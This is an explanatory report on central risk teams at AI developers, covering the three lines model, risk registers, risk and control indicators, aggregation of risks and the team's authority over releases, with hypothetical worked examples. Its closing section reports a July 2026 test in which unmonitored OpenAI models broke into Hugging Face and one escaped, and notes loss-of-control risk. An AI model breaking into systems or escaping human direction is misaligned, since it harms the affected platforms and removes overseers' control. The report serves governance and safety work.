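# Central Risk Teams in AI Companies: Role, Authority and Independence

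## What a central risk team is and where it sits in a company

A central risk team runs a company's risk process. Its staff track what could go wrong across the company, help and question the managers whose work creates those risks, and report the company's overall risk to the executives and the board of directors. A manager who launches a risky product remains responsible for its risks, even after the team has reviewed it. Banks have organised themselves this way for decades. Some researchers now propose the same arrangement for companies that develop the most capable AI models, where the possible harms range from cyberattacks to biological weapons.

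### An example company

A hypothetical AI developer has a research division that trains models and a product division that sells access to them. A safety research team studies how the models can misbehave and builds safeguards. A legal team advises on the law, and a small internal audit department checks whether the company's rules and controls work in practice. A board sits above them, appoints the chief executive and oversees the executives.

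The research division finishes a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The safety research team tests whether the model will help an attacker and finds that it mostly refuses. Two weeks before launch, the product division gives the model a web browser and lets it run code. Both teams have followed their own plans, but nobody repeats the test, because the product managers assume that the earlier result still holds and the safety researchers assume that the product division checks whatever it adds.

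Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, calls this a gap in risk coverage. A gap can arise because nobody is assigned to manage a risk, because two teams each believe the other is managing it, or because the person responsible lacks the time or expertise. A central risk team that sees every unit's plans can notice a missing test and ask who is responsible for it. It can also notice when several teams are paying for the same test, although Schuett thinks people overrate this saving. He would rather have too much coverage than a gap where a catastrophe is possible.

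The board has its own reason to want such a team, because outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them. The executives may also be poorly informed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns that managers at each level have an incentive to pass good news upwards, so only a small fraction of the information relevant to a risk decision may reach the top. Separate reports that each division writes about its own work do not give the board an account of the company's total risk.

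These arguments rest on plausibility, as Schuett says of his own. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms, lists several cases graded "moderate" or "severe", and Schuett thinks gaps in coverage plausibly caused some of them. There is no public data on how many.

### Risk owners, tolerances and the chief risk officer

A risk owner is the manager responsible for keeping a particular risk within its limit. In the example, the head of the product division would own the risk that customers use the model to break into computers. The head of research might own the risk that someone steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

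A company's risk tolerance is the level of risk it has said it will not exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as probability times severity over a period of time, such as a given chance per year of a given sum in damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, they suggest describing the event in words and putting a number only on its likelihood, such as a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a far stricter limit for aviation, of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the tolerance for AI too. Until that happens, they want developers to set and document their own. A company that states no tolerance still has one in effect, implied by its choice of safeguards, but most outsiders cannot work out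 what it is.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Suppose the product division estimates that its new coding tool, without safeguards, would have a 5% chance per year of enabling an attack that costs $500 million, and that the safeguards would stop 90% of such attacks. The residual risk is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year. If the company's tolerance is 1% a year, the product is within its limit. If testers later find that the safeguards stop only half of the attacks, the residual risk is 2.5%, and the owner has to strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the product. Real estimates are much rougher. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that present methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps risk below a given tolerance.

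The chief risk officer (CRO) heads the central risk team. The CRO is responsible for the risk process but does not own any of the risks it covers.

Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of a company's risks through one process instead of department by department. When departments managed risk separately, several departments of a bank could each do business with the same client, measure their exposure in different ways and stay within their own limits, while the bank as a whole was far too exposed to that client. Campos and colleagues note that most industries use "ERM" as the name of the central team. However, the *Statements of Position* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional association, in the version of July 2026, define ERM as a coordinated set of activities "rather than a single function" to identify, assess, manage, monitor and report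 risks. The IIA's usage is safer because a risk's owner is responsible for managing it, and a company that uses "ERM" as the name of a department may conclude that the department manages the risks.

### The three lines model

Most companies that have a central risk team use the three lines model to decide where it sits. The model divides duties among the people who deal with risk. The first line is the business units, which do the company's core work and take and manage risks. The central risk team belongs to the second line, which supports and challenges the business units and includes other specialists such as compliance staff. Internal audit is the third line and checks the work of the other two. The business units and the central risk team are part of management and answer to the chief executive. Internal audit answers to the board, so that the executives whose work it examines cannot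 suppress its findings.

| Group in the example company | Line | What it does about risk | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and product divisions | First | Take risks, own them and run the safeguards | Chief executive |
| Safety research team | Mostly first | Tests models and builds safeguards | Head of research |
| Central risk team, under the CRO | Second | Runs the risk process, supports and challenges the risk owners | Chief executive, with a further line to the board's risk committee |
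| Legal team | Second if it only advises, first if it has to secure compliance itself | Interprets legal duties | Chief executive |
| Internal audit | Third | Checks whether everyone else's risk work is adequate | The board's audit committee |

The model's origins are unclear; people have traced it to the armed forces, sport and quality control. In 1999 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the main global standard-setter for bank regulation, suggested a similar approach to overseeing risk. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), by the risk-software company Protecht, recounts that by 2003 the UK's Financial Services Authority was noting that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The title of CRO is a little older. James Lam, who took it in 1993 at GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, usually gets the credit for inventing it.

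Some banks had three lines before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, but widespread failures of risk management still helped cause it. Regulators kept the model and promoted it more strongly after the crisis. They paid more attention to CROs and board risk committees, and began to recommend the three lines by name. European associations of risk managers and internal auditors included the model in joint guidance in 2010, and a 2013 IIA paper spread it worldwide. In a survey that Huibers reported in 2015, 75% of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries said that their organisation followed it. In 2021, Bantleon and colleagues asked 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland the same question, and 88% said yes, including 96% of those at financial institutions. These are auditors describing their own employers, and a company can adopt the model only on paper.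 It is much less settled whether the model lowers risk.

The second line now has a stronger and a weaker version. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (July 2015) sets out the stronger one. Principle 6 calls for an independent risk management function under a chief risk officer (CRO), "with sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the ...". That function oversees risk-taking across the whole bank and should have the authority to do so. In February 2026 the Committee issued a consolidated version of all its guidance, about 75% shorter, for comment until 26 June. It still has a separate chapter on corporate governance.

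The IIA's version of the model gives the second line less authority than the Basel Committee's. In 2020 the IIA dropped the word "defence" from the name, after critics objected that a business succeeds only by taking risks. Its July 2026 text says the second line provides "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, welcomes this as a retreat from oversight, because he thinks a risk team's job is to help people make decisions. He probably overstates the change, because the 2020 model already had the second line supporting, monitoring and challenging, and Protecht finds no material difference between the two texts. The difference between the IIA and the Basel Committee matters more to an AI developer, because a company that says it follows the three lines model could have a risk team with authority over the whole company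 or one that only gives advice.

### What the team does, and what the CRO leaves to others

Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, define the central risk team specifically for AI developers. In their framework, the team is in charge of the risk management process. It supports and advises managers, challenges them on whether their decisions are sound, monitors risks, and prepares risk information for senior management and the board.

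In the example of the model with the web browser, a member of the central risk team sees from the launch plan that the product has changed since the safety test, and asks the head of product, who owns the misuse risk, for a new test. The safety research team runs it. The central risk team enters the result in the risk register, the company's single list of risks, and writes to the executives that the residual risk now exceeds the tolerance. If the head of product replies that the test was unrealistic, the central risk team examines that argument and may dispute it. The head of product or a committee of senior managers makes the launch decision.

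The CRO knows more about the company's risks than any other executive but does not decide on them. Campos and colleagues argue that the people who advise on a decision must be different from those who make it, to avoid a conflict of interest. A CRO who had approved a launch would have a stake in its success, and would later have to tell the board whether it had been wise. Senior managers also work under deadlines and performance targets, and they are likely to put these ahead of safety unless they have a colleague whose job is to challenge them.

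### Fitting the lines to an AI company

In 2023, Schuett applied each line of the model to AI companies. He describes several levels of responsibility among the people who build the systems. At a large technology company, the lowest level is the manager in charge of one AI product, or of the AI component of a larger product, such as the speech generator WaveNet in Google Assistant. At a smaller laboratory, it is the senior researcher who leads a project. The next level is the managers of wider product or research areas, and the highest is an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. He advises against splitting the top role between two executives because that dilutes responsibility.

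Schuett puts the central risk team and the legal team in the second line of defense. When he wrote, most large technology companies already had a risk management team, but it dealt mainly with risks to the business, such as lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Schuett would widen that team's duties to cover harm to society. He thinks a separate team for AI risk is less desirable, because it could then be unclear which team was responsible for what. His argument is sound but incomplete, because the existing team would also have to hire people who can judge technical tests. Someone who has spent a career on litigation risk cannot tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good. A company that only develops AI hardly faces this choice. Schuett suggests that laboratories without a risk team set one up, or give its tasks to one or more people elsewhere in the company.

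He concludes that companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to the technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams that many developers already have. These teams could do some of the work, but their members rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. For the third line, the large companies mostly have internal auditors who neglect AI's risks to society, while the laboratories know AI but usually have no internal auditors.

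### Groups that resemble a central risk team

Putting risk management in a safety research team creates a conflict. Its members understand the models best, but they also build safeguards, and the central risk team has to judge whether those safeguards are good enough. Marks raises the same difficulty about information security staff, who seem to stand in two lines at once because they design and run controls and also advise and challenge others. It helps to ask who made each control. Safety researchers are well placed to criticise the product division's rules on customer access, but they should not be the only judges of a filter they trained themselves. Their subject is also narrower than the central risk team's, and they may never hear about a contractor who has too much access to the company's servers.

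A release committee is a group of senior managers who decide whether to release a model. Campos and colleagues favour a senior committee for risk decisions, with clear go/no-go rules, and class it with the decision-makers. The central risk team prepares the papers that such a committee reads. The team also works between launches, when much can go wrong. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that an advanced model can do harm before any public release, through misuse by insiders, theft, or harmful actions of its own.

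Internal audit is the hardest function to tell apart from a central risk team, because both look across the whole company and report problems upwards. The central risk team helps run the risk process from day to day, while internal auditors stay outside that process and give the board evidence on whether it works. Gomez and colleagues describe an in-house audit department that reports directly to the board or its audit committee, is organisationally separate from both product and safety teams, and has pay and incentives that do not depend on developing or deploying models. Across industries, auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two to three years, whereas a risk team needs to know within the week that a safeguard has failed.

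Gomez and colleagues sort the possible audits at an AI developer into three levels. Model-level audits examine a model's behaviour and whether the tests of its dangerous abilities are valid. System-level audits cover what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of the weights. Governance-level audits check whether board oversight, release decisions and escalation (passing a disagreement upwards under a set rule) work properly. They also examine the central risk team's own performance. The 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax illustrates why a company needs audits at more than one level. Equifax had risk registers and written incident policies, and an auditor who read only these governance documents might have found them in order, but attackers got in through known flaws that staff had not patched.

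The same paper warns that an auditor drawn from a technical or safety team may end up auditing controls they recently helped design, and it calls for a cooling-off period first. A similar problem arises if internal auditors write the company's risk register and run its risk meetings, because nobody independent is left to point out what the register is missing. Companies often mix the two roles anyway. The IIA's *New research highlights increased synergy between internal audit and risk management* (March 2026) found that roughly 32% of internal audit leaders reported at least some involvement in second-line work. The IIA accepts such arrangements if safeguards protect the auditors' independence. A young AI company with three or four people to cover both jobs will be tempted to do the same, and it would then need someone from outside to audit whatever its own auditors had helped build.

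## How the team combines risk information from across the company

Researchers and product managers know more about their own models than a central risk team ever will, but the team can compare everyone's information. That only works if managers describe their risks in the same terms and keep the descriptions up to date.

### A shared list of risks

During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks lacked common terms and could not quickly add up their exposures across business lines and subsidiaries, or see where those exposures were concentrated. The Basel Committee responded in 2013 with eleven principles for banks, published in *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (BCBS 239). The largest international banks had until January 2016 to meet them. One precondition is a "dictionary" of concepts, so that staff across the bank define data in the same way.

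An AI developer needs such a dictionary too. One division may count an incident as severe if it costs outsiders $500 million, while another counts any theft of a model's weights. Teams may also measure risk from different baselines, and the resulting figures can't sensibly be added together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes developers who report only the risk a model adds to some baseline, such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If a company compares each model only with the one before, the total risk can climb for years without anyone noticing.

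The central risk team therefore writes one list of risk types and sets the baseline, time period and meaning of "severe" for each. It can borrow from published lists of AI risks, although these can look more complete than they are. Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and are less systematic about its tools and the setting in which people use it. The product division in the earlier example changed both when it gave a tested model a web browser.

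### An entry in the risk register

Campos and colleagues suggest that each entry in the risk register should include the owner, the risk level before and after safeguards, the indicators and their thresholds, and a plan of action. Ziosi and colleagues would add the assumptions behind the entry, how staff identified the risk, and a history of changes. The table shows a possible entry for the hypothetical coding tool from the previous section, after the product division has improved its safeguards. All the figures are invented.

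| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A customer uses the coding tool to break into computers and causes at least $500 million in damage |
| Risk owner | Head of the product division |
| Risk before safeguards | 5% a year |
| Residual risk | 0.4% a year; company tolerance 1% |
| KRI (size of the risk) | The model solves 62% of a set of hacking tasks; threshold 60% |
| External KRI | Monthly count of known criminal attacks that used AI tools |
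| KCI (strength of the safeguards) | Safeguards stop 92% of simulated attacks; minimum 80% |
| Link between KRI and KCI | From 60% of tasks solved, safeguards must stop at least 80% of attacks; from 75%, at least 90% |
| Assumptions | Attackers do not have the model's weights; the tool can browse the web and run code |
| How staff identified the risk | Workshop with security experts, then open-ended attempts to misuse the model |
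| Action plan | Safety researchers repeat the attack simulation by 15 December; product division adds identity checks for heavy users by 31 January |
| Version | 6; owner lowered residual risk from 0.5% after a filter upgrade |

The residual risk is 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004, or 0.4% a year. The 62% and the 92% are measurements, but the 5% is an estimate, and any error in it produces a proportional error in the result. The result also depends on the row of assumptions, because if thieves copy the weights, they can run the model without the company's filters, and the risk goes back to 5% or more. The head of research owns the risk of theft, so the product division's figure depends on a safeguard that another division runs.

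### How the tolerance and the thresholds fit together

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how large a risk is, and a key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. Campos and colleagues pair them so that if the KRI reaches a certain level, the KCI must reach a certain level too. Once a company has set any two of the KRI level, the KCI level and its risk tolerance, the third follows.

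The invented figures in the register show how. Let *r* be the yearly risk without safeguards at a given KRI score, *c* the share of attacks that the safeguards stop, and *T* the tolerance. The company stays within its tolerance if

*r* × (1 − *c*) ≤ *T*, which means *c* ≥ 1 − *T*/*r*.

If the company tolerates a risk of 1% and the risk before safeguards is 5%, the safeguards must stop at least 1 − 1/5 = 80% of attacks. If experts think that a model solving 75% of the tasks would double the risk before safeguards to 10%, the minimum rises to 90%. The company can also start from the safeguards. If they can stop at most 92% of attacks, the risk before safeguards can be at most 1% ÷ 0.08 = 12.5%, and the company must not let the model's hacking ability pass the corresponding score. If it releases the model with the 10% risk and safeguards that stop only 80% of attacks, it accepts a risk of 2%,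 which is twice the tolerance in its policy.

Campos and colleagues think developers will mostly have to start from the safeguards, because few exist against the gravest risks. A company can then mainly vary the model's capabilities. If a company cannot reach the required KCI threshold, they want it to pause development until it can.

The hardest step is estimating *r* from a test score. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the others' answers. The experts might be asked which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Unlike most test scores, results on tasks chosen this way would have a meaning outside the laboratory.

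In a fictional rule from the same paper, a company whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must maintain "security level 3" to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. That security level concerns theft of the model and would do little to stop a paying customer from misusing it, so a company would need a separate KCI for misuse, such as the number of conversations each month in which users get around the safeguards.

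A badly chosen KCI can make a safeguard look much better than it is. The 92% in the register is a share of whole attacks. A filter that refuses 92% of individual harmful requests is far weaker, because an attacker can keep trying. If each request has an independent 8% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends twenty has a 1 − 0.92^20, or about 81%, chance of succeeding at least once.

### Incidents and near misses

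Indicators cover only what someone thought to measure, so Campos and colleagues want developers to track real incidents after release too, for example through logs of customers' requests. Developers would set thresholds for these incidents as well, in case the earlier estimates were too optimistic.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Suppose an engineer finds that a faulty update turned off the coding tool's safeguards for a week, but no attacker took advantage. The safeguards' score in the last simulation is still 92%. But if such a lapse happens every year, they stop only about 90.2% of attacks on average, and the residual risk is nearer 0.49% than 0.4%. The risk is higher still if attackers notice the lapse and time their attacks to it. The central risk team can correct the register only if the engineer reports the lapse. Campos and colleagues point to aviation,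 where staff can report problems without fear of retaliation, and they think this matters for AI because people may discover new dangers by accident.

The central risk team can use public databases of AI incidents to learn what kinds of things go wrong at other companies, but it should not use them to estimate how often. The databases rely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that the recorded cases may be those that drew the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe.

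### Adding up five small risks

Suppose four other product teams have entries like the one for the coding tool. Each of the five teams reports a 0.4% yearly chance of a severe incident, and the company tolerates 1%. Every team compares its own figure with the tolerance and sees that it is well below the limit.

Each team has a 0.996 chance of getting through the year without an incident. If the five risks are independent, the chance that all five teams do so is 0.996^5, and the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.996^5, or about 1.98%. Although no single team's risk looks alarming, the combined risk is almost twice what the company said it would accept.

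Suppose instead that all five products rely on one safeguard, and that its failure causes an incident in each. The chance of any incident in a year is then only 0.4%, or one in 250, which is within the tolerance. But all five incidents happen at once, and at $500 million each they cause $2.5 billion in damage. If the risks were independent, the chance of all five in the same year would be about one in a trillion.

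| | Independent risks | One shared safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one incident in a year | 1.98% | 0.4% |
| Chance of two or more | 0.016% | 0.4% |
| Chance of all five | About one in a trillion | 0.4% |
| Average damage per year | $10 million | $10 million |

No single team can see either result, because each knows only its own 0.4%. The average damage is the same in both cases, so a company that looks only at averages will also miss the difference. The company needs separate limits on the chance of any severe incident and the chance of a very large one.

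Real cases usually lie between the two. If the central risk team knows nothing about how the risks are connected, the chance of at least one incident could be from 0.4% to 2%, which is the sum of the five risks. A prudent team would report 2% and then find out which filters, suppliers and staff the products share.

Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a risk budget that the company divides among its activities. An equal split would give each of the five teams 0.2%, and if incidents on different teams are independent, the chance of at least one would be just under 1%. The coding tool would then have to stop 1 − 0.2/5 = 96% of attacks. It now stops 92%, which is enough to meet the company's tolerance but not the tool's share of it. The company could give the coding tool more of the budget if it is especially valuable, but at least one other team would then get less.

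### The report to executives and the board

A board cannot read several hundred register entries. The Basel Committee expects reports to contain more summary and explanation the more senior their readers are. It also expects them to compare risks with the bank's limits, identify emerging concentrations, look ahead as well as back, and describe managers' progress on the measures they agreed to take. Reports should become more frequent in a crisis.

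For the example company, the team might report on the first page that the combined risk could be as high as 2%, against a tolerance of 1%, and that all five products depend on one filter. It might then list overdue actions and recommend a second, independently built safeguard. Executives will want a page like this before deciding on a release, but the board also needs one between releases.

BCBS 239 also requires a bank's board to know what its reports leave out, such as data from a subsidiary. An AI developer's board should know if nobody has tested the models that staff use internally, or if a figure is based on two experts' estimates that differed by a factor of ten. The board could not learn either fact from a colour-coded chart that just marks cyber misuse green.

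### How banks combine their risks

Banks and insurers have tried several ways of combining risks. The simplest is to add them up. Under Basel II, an earlier set of international capital rules, a bank calculated the capital it needed for bad loans, market losses and operational failures, then added the three amounts. The rules did not reduce the total to account for the chance that the losses would not all occur at once.

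Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, does give such credit in its standard formula, through correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two losses move in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For two risks that need capital of *A* and *B*, with correlation ρ, the total is √(*A*² + *B*² + 2ρ*AB*). If each needs $100 million, the total is $200 million at a correlation of 1, about $158 million at 0.25 and about $141 million at 0. Underestimating the correlation can therefore understate the required capital by nearly a third.

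*Developments in Modelling Risk Aggregation*, published by the Bank for International Settlements in 2010, draws on interviews with financial firms in North America, Europe and the Pacific. The firms increasingly agreed that ordinary correlations are a poor guide to which losses will coincide in a disaster. Few model users believed that an event with a modelled probability of 0.1% a year would happen only once in a thousand years. The credit firms claimed for diversification also depended on how they divided their risks into categories, even though the categories don't change the actual risk. Even so, most firms had done surprisingly little to change their methods.

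The shared filter in the example shows why correlations mislead. The five products' minor incidents ordinarily have unrelated causes, so an analyst who studied them would find a correlation near zero. But if somebody publishes a way around the filter, all five products fail at once. The central risk team would learn more from a list of shared safeguards than from years of data on minor incidents.

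Risk estimates can also cover different time periods. The BIS's 2009 paper *Range of practices and issues in economic capital frameworks* explains that banks typically measure market risk over days or weeks and credit risk over a year, which makes the two hard to combine. It also found no agreed best practice for how much to lower the combined total to reflect diversification between types of risk. AI developers will have the same problem with time periods when a model is on sale for only three months. At a steady rate, a risk of 0.4% a year is about 0.1% over three months, and the central risk team has to know which figure a product team has reported.

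### How well banks comply

Bank supervisors have checked several times whether the largest banks follow BCBS 239. For the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), they graded 31 banks on each principle, using data from June 2022. More than six years after the original deadline, only two banks complied fully with all the principles, and no principle was fully in place at every bank. Most banks complied at least "largely". Average grades for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports had fallen since 2019, although stricter inspections may explain part of the fall.

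Much of the problem came from old, fragmented computer systems and work that staff still did by hand. Several banks also lacked common definitions. Many had started programmes to comply but underfunded them, and their boards gave them too little attention.

More recent assessments are not much better. In *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025), the European Central Bank's supervisors write that progress "remains slow", and the average score for risk data at the banks they oversee did not improve in 2025. The Basel Committee's January newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), reports that banks still struggle to trace figures to their origin. Some also have trouble producing reliable reports at short notice in a crisis.

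A young AI company has fewer old computer systems to replace, so it could do better than the banks in that respect. But better software will not make boards more attentive or budgets larger, and an AI developer's products change much faster than a bank's.

### Why the method transfers only in part

AI developers can copy most of banks' methods for keeping information in order, such as using common definitions and checking reports against original data, but banks' calculations transfer less well.

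Banks have long records of defaults, price movements and fraud. AI developers have had few severe events, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low. A company would need about 300 years without a severe incident to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that its yearly chance of one is below 1% (0.99^298 is roughly 0.05). The 0.4% in the register can therefore only come from models and expert judgement. Banks face the same problem with their most extreme losses, but they can check their models against many smaller ones.

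Banks also mainly measure their own losses, in money, and hold capital to absorb them. If an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims are outsiders, and the company's reserves cannot make up for the harm. A developer that copied the banks' approach too closely would count the cost of lawsuits but not the deaths. The central risk team has to count harm to outsiders directly, so it has no natural common unit for combining risks.

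Ziosi and colleagues list financial damage, physical injury, loss of public trust and violations of rights as harms that may be impossible to compare. In their safety frameworks, developers mostly assess risks one at a time and often do not explain how to combine them. It is also unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. In some established industries, a company can offset a higher risk in one place with a lower risk in another. This is hard to defend when the people who bear the higher risk gain nothing from the lower one. A central risk team can avoid part of the problem by keeping a separate total for each kind of harm. Even BCBS 239 does not require banks to express all risks in one measure.

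Many of the inputs to these totals cannot yet be measured well. Ziosi and colleagues stress that a capability test measures what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. Small changes in a test's wording can alter the result, and testers may fail to bring out the model's full ability. Many safeguards are too new to have a record in real use. There are no relevant historical data on loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction.

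Methods for estimating risk are more developed for cyber misuse. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how much AI helps with each and combines the estimates statistically. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The results still depend on uncertain inputs, and a single figure can look more precise than it is. If the coding tool's risk before safeguards could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, and its safeguards might stop between 80% and 95% of attacks, the residual risk is between 0.1% and 2%. That range includes both the register's 0.4% and a figure twice the tolerance.

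### Where the process breaks

Entries in a risk register go out of date because each describes a particular model with particular tools and safeguards, and a product team can change any of these in an afternoon. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests after set increases in the computing power used for training, and at fixed intervals because new tools and better prompts can make an existing model more capable. A yearly review of the register would miss most of these changes. It would be safer to give every entry an expiry date and to reopen it automatically whenever the product team changes the model or its tools.

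Some risks fit no existing category. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long inputs. Analysts who studied biological weapons had worried about what a model learned in training, but a user can also give such a model many scientific papers and ask for help with them. To catch such surprises, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended testing, in which insiders and outside experts look for dangers without a fixed list. If the risk register accepts only listed types of risk, a tester will either file a new danger under the nearest heading, even if it fits poorly, or leave it out. The central risk team should therefore keep a heading for unclassified risks and have a senior manager own each one until it is classified.

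The most serious weakness is that business units choose what the central risk team sees. A product manager can report the most flattering of several tests, or describe an incident as a routine fault. Bad news also gets lost as it moves up through management, even when no one intends to deceive. If three levels of management each pass on half of it, only an eighth reaches the top.

The Basel Committee expects a bank's risk staff to have enough access to the underlying data to check reports against it, and expects people with specialist data skills to validate the whole process independently. At an AI developer, the central risk team would need direct access to the complete test results, incident tickets and safeguard logs, so that it could count incidents itself instead of relying on a selection from the product division. If the division reported two incidents last quarter and the tickets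 show nine, the team should ask about the other seven and tell the board about the discrepancy.

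## What power the team has over releases and other risky decisions

When a central risk team discovers unreported incidents, its ability to get someone to act on them depends on the authority that the board and the chief executive have given it.

### Five levels of authority

The table lists the levels of power from weakest to strongest. A company can give the team different levels of power over different risks, for example a veto over decisions that could let someone steal a model's weights, but only an advisory role on lawsuits.

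| Authority | Who can go ahead against the team's view | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The risk owner, without giving a reason | Often nothing beyond an email |
| Written answer | The risk owner, after giving reasons | The objection, the reply and who signed it |
| Forced escalation | A release committee or the chief executive | Both sides' arguments, the decision and who made it |
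| Binding limit | Only the body that set the limit, usually the board | The measurement, any breach, and any exception with its expiry date |
| Veto | Nobody, or only the board | The refusal, the grounds and what would lift it |

Advice takes little time or effort and is usually enough, since few risk owners want an accident. It fails when a manager is close to a deadline, which is often when it matters most. Advisers who lose several arguments in a row may also start to soften their objections.

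A manager who has to answer the central risk team's objections in writing knows that a regulator may read the reply after an accident, and that alone will change some decisions. But over time, replies tend to shrink to a stock phrase such as "risk accepted". The team can guard against this by counting these replies and reporting the number to the board, which would want to know why, for example, thirty of the year's forty objections got one-line answers.

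When the risk team and the risk owner disagree, forced escalation moves the decision from the owner to a more senior committee. The launch has to wait until the committee decides, or customers will already have the product while the committee is still discussing it. An automatic trigger also helps, such as a test score within three points of a threshold or an objection still open after five days. A team that has to choose each time whether to go over a colleague's head will probably do so too rarely. But if the team escalates everything, busy executives will start approving its cases without reading them.

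If the board sets a binding limit months before a launch, such as requiring safeguards to stop at least 80% of attacks, nobody has to debate the standard on launch day. But people then have a reason to manipulate the measurement. In January 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, whose London traders went on to lose more than $6 billion, exceeded its limit on estimated daily losses. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the bank ended the breach by switching to a new model that roughly halved the estimate. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl found something similar among loan officers in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020). When an application failed the bank's automatic scoring, officers whose pay depended on loan volume tended to change the data and resubmit it until it passed. At an AI developer, a product team could rerun a hacking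 test with weaker prompts until the score fell below the threshold. The central risk team therefore needs control over how staff run tests and a log of every attempt.

A CRO with a veto can block a launch that everyone else wants. This may make the CRO too cautious, because CROs are blamed for accidents but get little credit for useful products.

### An ambiguous test result

Suppose the product division wants to put a new model into its coding tool in two weeks. The safety research team runs its usual hacking tasks, and the model solves 73% of them. When one tester lets the model retry the steps it failed, it solves 77%. The safeguards stop 88% of simulated attacks, down from 92% with the old model. The rule in the risk register requires them to stop at least 80% if the model scores below 75%, and at least 90% otherwise. The tool therefore passes only if 73% is the right score.

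The head of product, who owns the risk, uses the old model's figure of 5% a year as the risk before safeguards and gets a residual risk of 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.6%. The central risk team uses the 10% that experts estimated for a model that solves 75% of the tasks and gets 1.2%, which is above the company's tolerance of 1%. Nobody has estimated the risk for scores between the old model's and 75%, so the register doesn't show which figure to use. On day 3 the central risk team recommends a delay until the filter is stronger, but whether the company delays depends on the team's authority.

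| Day | The team can only advise | The team can force escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The head of product says in a meeting that no customer would use the retry set-up | The head of product says the same in writing |
| 5 | Launch preparations continue | The launch goes on hold, and the case goes to the release committee |
| 7 | | The committee orders a repeat of the test with retries, and work on the filter |
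| 12 | | The model averages 76% over twenty runs |
| 14 | The tool launches with safeguards that stop 88% of attacks | |
| 20 | | The improved filter stops 91% of attacks |
| 23 | | The tool launches, nine days late |
| Next board meeting | The board reads that all tests were "within thresholds" | The board reads both scores and the committee's reasons |

The delay lowers the residual risk from 1.2% to 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.9%. At $500 million an attack, that reduces the average damage by $1.5 million a year, and nine days of lost sales could easily cost more. The head of product could make that argument to the committee, and some members might agree. But a manager with a sales target is the wrong person to weigh the sales against the damage, because the company gets the sales while outsiders bear the damage.

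Forced escalation does not guarantee the safer choice. The committee could still have asked the board for an exception to the 90% rule and launched on day 14, but it would have known about the second score, and its members' names would have been on the request. With a purely advisory team, the other executives would never have learned that there were two scores.

A binding limit that also covered cases of doubt would have made the meeting unnecessary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law, describes how OpenAI has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Under a similar rule, one credible score of 77% in the example would be enough to hold the launch until the safeguards stopped 90% of attacks.

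### Training runs and internal use

A team that uses these powers only at launch can miss risky decisions made earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the unreleased model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Running the test with little monitoring was itself a risky decision, and a launch review would have come too late to catch it.

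OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a run needs. The company requires it for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its more capable models. Few research managers would probably accept that increase on a colleague's advice.

A second event pushed OpenAI in the same direction. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards for a model at that level while it is still in development, whatever the plans for release. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical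 level. By the end of the month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

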